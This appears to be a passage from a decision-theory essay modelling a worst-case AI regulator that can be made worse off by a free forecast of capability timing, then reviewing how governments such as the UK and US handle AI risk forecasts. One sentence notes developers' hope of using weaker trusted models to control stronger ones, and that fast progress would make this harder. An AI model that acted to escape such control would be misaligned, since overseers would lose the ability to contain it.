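A regulator that decides by worst cases can face the same problem as the agent with two urns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* suggests the maxmin rule for a regulator that wants its conclusion to hold under every probability distribution the evidence allows. The numbers in the following model are invented for illustration and don't estimate any real risk.

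The regulator must either license a class of AI systems or restrict it. Licensing is worth 2 if the systems cause no serious harm and −6 if they do. Restricting is worth 0 either way. If harm has probability h, licensing is worth 2(1 − h) − 6h, or 2 − 8h, so licensing is better than restricting when h is below 25 per cent. The regulator puts the overall chance of harm at 20 per cent, which makes licensing worth 0.4.

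A forecaster now offers to say, for free, whether some capability will arrive early or late. The forecast is always right, and early and late arrival each have probability 1/2. Experts dispute whether early arrival raises or lowers the chance of harm. Let that chance be 0.2 + d if the capability arrives early and 0.2 − d if late, where d could be anything from −0.15 to 0.15.

| | Chance of harm | Expected value of licensing | Lowest value | Choice |
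|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | License |
| After "early" | 5% to 35% | −0.8 to 1.6 | −0.8 | Restrict |
| After "late" | 5% to 35% | −0.8 to 1.6 | −0.8 | Restrict |

Before the forecast, d makes no difference, because it changes the chance of harm by equal and opposite amounts in the two cases. After either answer, the worst case is a 35 per cent chance of harm, so the regulator restricts and gets 0. Under consistent planning, the regulator foresees this, and the forecast is worth −0.4. Recursive evaluation gives the same figure.

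An official defending this policy would have to take the odd position that one of two pieces of news is coming, that either would justify restriction, and that the regulator should license as long as it hears neither.

As with the committee and the urns, no expert would refuse the forecast if the decision were theirs. They value it at between 0, if d is within 0.05 of zero, and 0.4, if d is 0.15 or −0.15. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* recommends reporting this range separately from the value under the decision rule. In its example, about managing the side effects of chemotherapy, complete information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient depending on the prior, and about £189 under the maxmin rule. Here the regulator's value, −0.4, lies outside the experts' range, so reporting only the range would wrongly suggest that the forecast could do no harm.

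### Zero value and negative value

The regulator has no reason to seek or avoid a forecast worth 0, and nothing changes if someone else publishes it. With a forecast worth −0.4, the regulator would give up any amount below 0.4 to avoid it and would prefer that nobody published it.

If the forecast cost the regulator 0.1 to produce, the regulator would decline it in both cases. Declining to buy the forecast therefore doesn't show that the regulator would be worse off with it, but being willing to give something up to avoid it would.

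The two values also have different causes. A forecast is worth 0 if the regulator would do the same thing whatever it heard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes this point about safety tests, whose value depends on whether decision-makers let the results affect deployment. In his model, a new system's initial risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1 and 99 per cent. Developers test the system as they make it safer, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Testing raises expected utility in this model, and by Good's theorem free tests could not have lowered it, because the decision-maker has a single prior.

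The worst-case regulator is worse off with the forecast because it lets the forecast affect its decision, so urging it to respond more to evidence would not help.

### What the loss depends on

In this model, the forecast has a negative value only if four conditions hold together:

- The regulator has a firm overall estimate of harm.
- Experts dispute the link between the signal and harm.
- The decision is near its threshold.
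- The regulator cannot commit itself to a response in advance.

Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change to the model | Value without the forecast | Value with it | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 (license) | 0 (restrict) | −0.4 |
| Overall harm may itself be 35% | 0 (restrict) | 0 (restrict) | 0 |
| Chance of early arrival is 40% to 60% | 0.16 (license) | 0 (restrict) | −0.16 |
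| d is between −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.4 (license) | 0.4 (license) | 0 |
| d is between 0 and 0.15 | 0.4 (license) | 0.2 (restrict only if early) | −0.2 |
| Regulator fixes its response beforehand | 0.4 (license) | 0.4 (license) | 0 |

Suppose the chance of harm could be anything from 5 to 35 per cent after "early" and, separately, anything from 5 to 35 per cent after "late". The disputes no longer cancel out to give a firm overall estimate, so the overall chance could be as high as 35 per cent. The regulator restricts with or without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 0 rather than a negative amount. These beliefs form the rectangular hull of the original prior set, and they also meet the condition in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*.

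A better forecast could still help this regulator. If overall harm is between 20 and 35 per cent, and everyone agrees that late arrival lowers it by 15 points, the regulator will license after a forecast of "late". The forecast then raises the regulator's worst-case value from 0 to 0.2.

Doubt about the arrival date also weakens the overall estimate. If the chance of early arrival is between 40 and 60 per cent, overall harm could be as high as 23 per cent, and licensing is worth only 0.16 before the forecast. Once the range widens to between one third and two thirds, licensing is worth nothing in the worst case, so the regulator has nothing to lose by receiving the forecast.

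The forecast cannot hurt a regulator that already restricts, but only because the model gives restricting a certain payoff of 0. Bostrom would reject that assumption. He counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes among the harms of forgoing superintelligence. Suppose instead that restricting has an average payoff of 0, but its payoff could be 1 after "early" and −1 after "late", or the reverse. A regulator that fears a 35 per cent chance of harm, whatever the forecast, restricts if it hears nothing. After either forecast, its worst-case payoff is −1 from restricting and −0.8 from licensing, so it licenses. Hearing the forecast therefore lowers its worst-case payoff from 0 to −0.8 and moves it to the riskier policy.

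**A disputed link.** If d is within 0.05 of zero, the chance of harm is at most 25 per cent after either answer, so the regulator still licenses and the forecast is worth 0. At exactly 25 per cent the regulator is indifferent, and the table assumes it keeps to its plan. Recursive evaluation would still show a loss here, for the same reason as with four to six black marbles.

The regulator can still lose from the forecast when the experts agree on the direction of the effect. Suppose they all accept that early arrival is at least as dangerous as late arrival, so d is between 0 and 0.15. The regulator restricts after "early" because d may be large. Before seeing the forecast, it fears that d is 0 and that it will give up half of its licences for nothing, so the forecast is worth −0.2. The loss disappears only when the experts also agree that d is at least 0.05, where restricting after "early"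 breaks even.

**A decision near its threshold.** "Near" depends on how large the dispute is. Let d range up to 0.08 in either direction, and vary the overall chance of harm:

| Overall chance of harm | Worst case after either answer | Choice without and with the forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23% | License, license | 0 |
| 18% | 26% | License, restrict | −0.56 |
| 20% | 28% | License, restrict | −0.40 |
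| 24% | 32% | License, restrict | −0.08 |
| 30% | 38% | Restrict, restrict | 0 |

The loss is greatest when the worst case only just crosses the threshold, because the regulator then gives up a licence it values highly. A regulator at 24 per cent had little to gain from licensing, so it loses little by refusing. Grünwald and Halpern find something similar in their prediction problem, where ignoring the signal does much better than using it if the event's known probability is close to 0 or 1.

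The forecast harms the regulator only if the regulator can't commit in advance. A regulator that can bind itself to grant the license regardless of the forecast keeps its value of 0.4, and the forecast is worth 0. If someone is going to publish the forecast anyway, the ability to commit is worth 0.4.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* argues that analysts deciding which research to fund always have this protection, because they are free not to act on inconclusive evidence. A regulator may legally have the same freedom and still not use it, like the agent with the urns.

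*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) helps explain the problem by treating the decision as a game against a bookmaker who chooses the true distribution. If the bookmaker must choose before the signal appears, the agent's best response may be to ignore the signal. If the bookmaker chooses afterwards, the agent has to guard against the worst distribution for the signal it has seen. A regulator that reconsiders after the forecast behaves as if an opponent could set d to 0.15 after hearing "early" and to −0.15 after hearing "late". But the link between timing and harm does not change with the forecast, which is a good reason for the regulator to fix its response in advance. The rule should cover only the forecast, so that the regulator can still react if someone later works out the value of d.

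### Adding a study of the link

Suppose the forecast comes with a study that settles d. The regulator then has a single prior, and Good's theorem applies.

| Size of d, in either direction | What the regulator does | Gain over licensing without the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | Licenses whatever the forecast says | 0 |
| 0.10 | Restricts only after the more dangerous answer | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | Restricts only after the more dangerous answer | 0.4 |

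With both the forecast and the study, no value of d yields a loss. Under the maxmin rule, the two together are worth 0 beforehand, because d may turn out to be small. The study alone is also worth 0, because overall harm is 20 per cent whatever d is. The forecast alone is worth −0.4. The regulator should therefore ask for the study first and accept the forecast once it has the result.

A forecast of harm itself would be better still. If the regulator could learn whether the systems would cause harm, it would license them in the 80 per cent of cases where they would not. Its expected payoff would be 1.6, which is 1.2 more than without the forecast. Nobody can supply a perfect forecast of harm, but even an unreliable one could not hurt a maxmin regulator that knew how often the forecast was wrong. Accurate information about something else can hurt the regulator when the connection between that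 thing and harm is unclear.

### Would early arrival raise or lower harm?

Early arrival leaves less time to make AI systems safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. It calls both figures very uncertain and notes that researchers have worked far more on predicting when such systems will arrive than on how the date affects the risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, adds that progress after an early arrival would probably be faster. Developers hope to use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones, and rapid progress would make that harder.

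There are also reasons to expect late arrival to increase the risk. Forethought suggests that today's methods may be unusually safe because developers first train models on human writing, which gives the models a good grasp of human values. A capability that arrives late may come from a different method. Late arrival also means more years of exposure to dangers such as engineered pandemics before advanced AI can help prevent them. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause in AI development, progress could be explosive when the pause ends.

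That last argument is about deliberate delay, which the forecast does not report. A capability may also arrive late because it is hard to build, and in that case Forethought expects slower progress afterwards. The regulator needs to know how much harm to expect given that the capability arrives late, whatever the reason, and it cannot learn that from an estimate of what a pause would cause.

Part of the dispute comes from loose definitions. If "harm" means only what the licensed systems do, a growing risk of pandemics from other sources is no argument for early arrival. The date that separates early from late arrival matters too. Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable with fully automated AI research by 2035 than by 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more valuable than by 2045. By that measure, early arrival is worse if the dividing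 date falls between 2027 and 2035, and better if it falls between 2035 and 2045. A regulator could narrow d just by stating which harms and dates it means.

Surveys give some idea of whether the first two conditions hold in practice. The AI researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would make them more optimistic for humanity, though few wanted a large change from the current speed. This suggests a dispute about direction, but the question was about optimism rather than the chance of any particular harm.

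Firm overall estimates can also coexist with disputed conditional ones, at least in economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that economists' overall forecasts for the US economy were fairly close together but diverged when the economists had to assume rapid AI progress. Most of the experts' disagreement concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. This only partly resembles the model. The economists may agree overall because they give the rapid scenario little weight, whereas the regulator's overall estimate is firm because two disputes cancel exactly.

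METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the results count against both of the model's conditions. The survey asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving of world energy use within a year. Both groups thought these events would be more likely if AI progress became three times as fast, so they agreed about direction. They disagreed widely about the overall level, with the specialists' median estimates above 18 per cent for every event and the superforecasters' below 0.5 per cent. The survey asked about faster progress rather than early arrival, and eighteen people are too few to settle the matter. But a maxmin regulator that took both groups seriously, and whose threshold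 lay between their estimates, would restrict before hearing any forecast. If restriction had a sure payoff, no forecast could then make the regulator worse off.

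## How far the result explains or justifies governments that decline AI risk forecasts

The worst-case regulator in the licensing model would give something up to avoid a free forecast. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any government has behaved this way. A government without a forecast may have declined one or never asked for one, and one that has a forecast may ignore it. Of these, only declining a free forecast suggests that officials expected it to leave them worse off.

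### What governments have asked for

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that assessment. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, nominated members of its advisory panel. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, helps run the report's secretariat.

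This edition contains probabilistic forecasts that the writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. In one, the experts' median estimate is that AI will use 7.4 per cent of US electricity by the end of 2030. But the governments did not commission these forecasts, because the writers had full discretion over the content. The forecasts also concern AI's capabilities and growth more than its dangers. In the chapter on risks, Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not imply it is likely.

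The UK government uses scenarios for its own planning. The Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. The report describes five possible futures and treats their likelihood as out of scope. The office argues that, unlike risk, "uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This is close to Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty, but it goes too far, because more data can narrow a range of probabilities even when it cannot reduce the range to a single number.

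The office had better reasons to leave out probabilities. Its scenarios overlap, and it expects the real future to combine elements of several, so they are not separate possibilities whose probabilities would add up to one. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that departments can use them to test policies. A probability for one of them would therefore not be a forecast of what will happen.

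The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a similar approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026). Its four scenarios run from a halt in AI progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the scenarios and call all four plausible. The European Union takes part in the international assessment through its nominee to the panel. The five scenarios in *The future of AI* come from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that is not an EU institution.

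US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of advanced AI over several time horizons, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence. It must report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The law does not require probabilities, although Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the committee's task as forecasting AI development.

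### The nearest thing to a refusal

The US executive has also distanced itself from two international assessments. The Department of Commerce supported the 2025 edition of the safety report, but the 2026 panel lists no US representative. Bengio, the report's chair, said that US officials commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. They have not explained whether they objected to its contents or to international agreements in general. Either way, they had read the drafts they commented on, so declining to sign did not keep them from learning the findings.

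The second case is a United Nations vote to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US delegate invoked sovereignty and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She objected to who was doing the assessing. The panel's annual reports will synthesise existing research, which US officials can read whether or not the panel exists. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 member states attended the first session of a related UN dialogue on AI in July 2026.

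None of these documents records a government turning down a free forecast of AI risk, or asking for a probability of harm and then ignoring the answer. The UK comes closest to the second. Its AI Security Institute helped to produce a report containing probabilities in February, then helped to write scenarios without any in June. But the UK holds the copyright in the February report and publishes it for anyone to use, which a government trying to avoid the information would be unlikely to do.

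### Do officials reason like the worst-case regulator?

In the licensing model, the forecast does harm only if the regulator has a firm estimate of overall harm while experts dispute what the forecast implies for it. The UK scenarios do contain a disputed link between AI progress and safety:

| AI progress by 2030 | Scenario | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Security measures contain most harms |
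| Slows | Open Frontier | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | Systems are mostly secure |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | Systems are generally safe |
| Takes off | Take-Off | Systems with unintended goals pose severe risks |

A minister who learned for certain that progress would slow would not know whether to expect the first row or the second. The second is also less secure than either scenario in which progress continues, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. (The Government Office for Science chose contrasting scenarios on purpose, so the table does not measure how far experts disagree.)

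There is no firm overall estimate of the risk. The office warns that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm if governments do not intervene, but it does not estimate how likely that is. Forecasters who do give numbers disagree enormously, as the specialists and superforecasters in METR's pilot survey did.

In one small sample, forecasters disagreed less about the pace of AI progress than about the level of risk, which is the reverse of what the licensing model requires. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.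 These figures appear to come from the METR survey too, so they are not independent evidence.

A worst-case regulator that takes the specialists' estimates seriously would probably restrict AI with or without a forecast, so the forecast would be worth 0 to it if restricting had a sure payoff. If the regulator instead dismisses the alarmed specialists and believes the superforecasters, its highest credible estimate is probably so far below its threshold for restricting AI that no credible forecast would change its decision, and the forecast is again worth 0. The forecast has negative value only for a regulator whose highest credible estimate is just below its threshold, and there is no evidence in the official record that any government is in that position.

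The US government does not seem to follow the worst-case rule, at least for harm from AI. At the end of June 2026, the Department of Commerce lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that had raised security concerns. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the decision as one of a series of reversals. A regulator that guarded against the harm that specialists estimate would be very unlikely to have relaxed its controls.

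The worst case for US officials may be falling behind a rival. The US delegate at the United Nations spoke of technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition". For a government that thinks this way, permitting AI development is the cautious choice. If it also regards the payoff from permitting as certain, no signal can make it worse off.

### Scenario planning gives no reason to refuse

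An official who plans with scenarios, attaches no probabilities to them and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad is a very cautious kind of maxmin agent. Free information cannot make such an official worse off.

1. Let a\* be the policy the official would choose without a forecast, and let w be its payoff in its worst scenario.
2. A forecast rules out some scenarios. In each of those that remain, a\* still pays at least w.
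3. The official will abandon a\* only for a policy whose worst remaining scenario is at least as good, so the new policy also pays at least w in every remaining scenario.
4. Whatever the forecast turns out to be, the official therefore gets at least w.

This official's set of priors already includes every distribution over the scenarios, so splicing adds nothing to it. A forecast that makes some scenarios less likely without ruling any out has no effect, because the official considers only the worst scenario.

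Information hurts the regulator in the licensing model because the regulator relies on an average over two disputed cases. Officials who decline to put a number on overall harm have no such average to lose. The UK's refusal to estimate likelihoods therefore removes the main reason a worst-case planner could have for avoiding forecasts, even though the refusal may at first look like an aversion to them.

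### Other reasons to decline

Governments have more ordinary reasons to do without a forecast, but cost is a weak one for a large government. METR's pilot survey needed only eighteen forecasters, and the UK helps staff a report with over 100 expert contributors.

Distrust of forecasters has more support. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will acquire particular capabilities, and that performance on standard tests is a poor guide to what systems do in practice. Even estimates of past progress are uncertain. Studies put the yearly improvement in the efficiency of training methods at about threefold, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. An official could reasonably conclude that a precise probability of disaster would give false confidence.

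Governments may also decline forecasts to avoid political exposure. If a minister receives an estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and does nothing, critics can later use the estimate against them. A published estimate also creates pressure to act at once, whether or not any available action would help. Political priorities make such estimates even less welcome. A Lawfare article on the G7 group of large democracies describes a retreat from talk of AI safety towards messages about prosperity.

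Publishing a forecast can even change the risk. If a government announced that a powerful capability was close, developers might hurry to reach it first. The forecast would then not be free information, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser could refuse it too.

One way to separate these motives would be to offer the same official a forecast on different terms:

| Reason for declining | Free and private | Free and public | Free and public, with the response fixed beforehand | Free and private, with a study that settles what it implies for harm |
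|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Distrust of forecasters | Accepts but ignores it | Does not mind | Does not mind | Accepts if the study is convincing |
| Fear of blame | Accepts if sure it will not leak | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts if sure it will not leak |
| Pressure to act | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Worst-case rule | Refuses | Refuses | Has no reason to refuse | Has no reason to refuse |

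If an official refused a free private forecast but accepted the same forecast together with the study, that would suggest the result explains the refusal, because none of the ordinary motives would lead to that combination. To test whether cost or distrust is the reason, the forecaster could charge a small fee or supply a record of past accuracy and see which one changes the official's answer.

Even a documented refusal would not by itself show that a government was ambiguity-averse. In the Heidelberg experiment, most of the people who gave up money to keep a ball's colour hidden were not. Governments are also not single agents. The US Congress demanded a public report on AI's trajectory within months of the executive branch voting against the UN panel. This fits an objection to international bodies better than an objection to the information itself.

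### The case for not knowing

A refusal might still be justified, even if no government has refused on these grounds. The argument for refusing is strongest when the present minister thinks, with good reason, that a policy is sound, but a later minister would see the forecast's wide range of possible harm, focus on the worst case and cancel the policy. If the present minister cannot bind the later one, withholding the forecast may be the only way to protect the policy.

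The worry that a risk forecast will lead later officials to reverse policy is realistic. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against overreacting to technical advances that may have no practical effect, and say that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Chatham House calls the US approach to controlling powerful models volatile and argues that it undermines safety and governance worldwide. Officials who have seen such reversals might well hesitate to accept a forecast that could give their successors a reason for another.

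The argument is also stronger for a government than for the agent with the urns. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that the urn agent protects itself against its own reasoning, which it could change. A minister cannot change how a successor will reason, and the successor may have different priorities and advisers.

But this argument does not depend on ambiguity. Suppose the present minister has a single prior and knows exactly how a capability's timing affects harm. With the payoffs of the licensing model, permitting without a forecast is worth 0.4. Suppose also that the successor will panic with probability r and restrict regardless of the forecast's content, but will otherwise use the forecast well.

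| How far early arrival raises harm above the 20 per cent average, and late arrival lowers it | Value if the successor uses the forecast well | The present minister should withhold it if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 points | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 15 points | 0.8 | 1/2 |

The present minister maximises expected utility and still has reason to withhold the forecast. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the person who values the information will also choose how to use it. The result about sets of priors adds only that the successor need not be foolish to restrict after either answer. A careful successor who followed the maxmin rule and did not know how timing affects harm would do the same.

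The table also shows that the more useful a forecast is, the more certain the minister must be that the successor will misuse it before withholding it is justified. Worry about overreaction alone does not justify withholding a forecast that would often lead to a better decision.

### Ignorance is a weak commitment

A government's ignorance protects its policy only while the ignorance lasts, and the government has little control over how long that is. Researchers, companies and other governments publish AI forecasts whether or not a ministry commissions one. Declining to commission a forecast therefore does not stop a later minister from seeing one, but makes it more likely that the minister will first see it in a newspaper, without advice on what it means.

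A government that refuses a forecast of whether a capability will arrive early or late will still find out when the capability arrives or fails to. A minister who would cancel a licence after a forecast of early arrival will probably cancel it after the arrival itself. Refusing the forecast can therefore protect only actions that the government takes before then and cannot undo.

A successor can also end the ignorance by asking for a forecast. Commissioning one takes weeks or months longer than reacting to an existing one. Defenders of refusal might cite this delay, but it will not stop a successor who is determined to reconsider the policy.

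### Rules and studies

A government that fears it will overreact to a forecast can decide how to respond before seeing it. In the licensing model, fixing the response raises the forecast's value from −0.4 to 0. India's technology minister recommends a similar approach for AI developers in a foreword to the safety report. Under "if-then" commitments, developers state in advance what they will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous capability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks. Most of these schemes are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

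Under a similar rule for forecasts, a change in the expected date of a capability would not by itself change a licence, but new evidence about how the capability causes harm would trigger a review. The review matters because Bengio and colleagues want regulation that can adapt to rapid changes in the pace of AI progress. Ignoring all news would keep officials from overreacting, but it would also keep them from adapting.

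The US reversals show that an executive can quickly undo its own decisions, so such a rule needs some protection. A legislature could write it into law, or require a minister to publish reasons and wait a fixed period before departing from it. The protection need not be strong, because the rule only has to be harder to break than a decision to refuse a forecast is to reverse.

When a government requests a forecast, it can also ask what the forecast would imply. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study that did this on a small scale. Forecasters said how their estimates would change if AI systems surpassed human researchers. A regulator could ask the same people how likely a specified harm would be if a capability arrived before a given date, and how likely if it arrived after. Their answers would show how large the dispute is and which assumptions cause it, though they would not settle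 it.

Some official work already considers the future of AI together with its practical consequences. The US steering committee must cover in one report the likely path of advanced AI, its use by adversaries, its effects on military operations and the guardrails it would require. The Government Office for Science encourages each department to take a scenario and ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" If officials received a forecast alongside such work, they would be less likely to have only a wide range and a worst case to go on.

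Given these remedies, a government has a case for refusing a forecast only if it cannot reverse its decision, nobody else will publish the forecast in time, a successor is likely to misuse it, and there is no chance to commit to a response or study the link first. An emergency might briefly meet all these conditions, but an ongoing policy of not commissioning forecasts hardly could, because the government would have years to write a rule or pay for a study.

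### Other people who could use the forecast

The regulator's loss comes from its own decision rule, which most people who could use the forecast do not share. A legislator with a single prior never expects to lose from free information relevant to their own decisions, such as how much to spend on emergency planning. Hospitals, schools and employers also have to prepare for changes in AI and could plan better if they knew when to expect them.

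A legislature might still have reason to avoid the forecast if its only influence ran through the regulator. It would then be in the position of Mrs. Black, whose committee makes the final decision. But a legislature can usually address this by changing the regulator's instructions.

Forecasts also matter to countries with little influence over AI development. At the UN vote, Iran's delegate called for developing countries to benefit from impartial scientific guidance, and El Salvador's delegate, speaking also for Estonia, said the panel would help base cooperation on evidence. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* gives the Australian public the report's range of outlooks to 2030. A regulator that suppressed a forecast to protect one licensing decision would deprive these readers of it, and its estimate of −0.4 would not include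 their losses.
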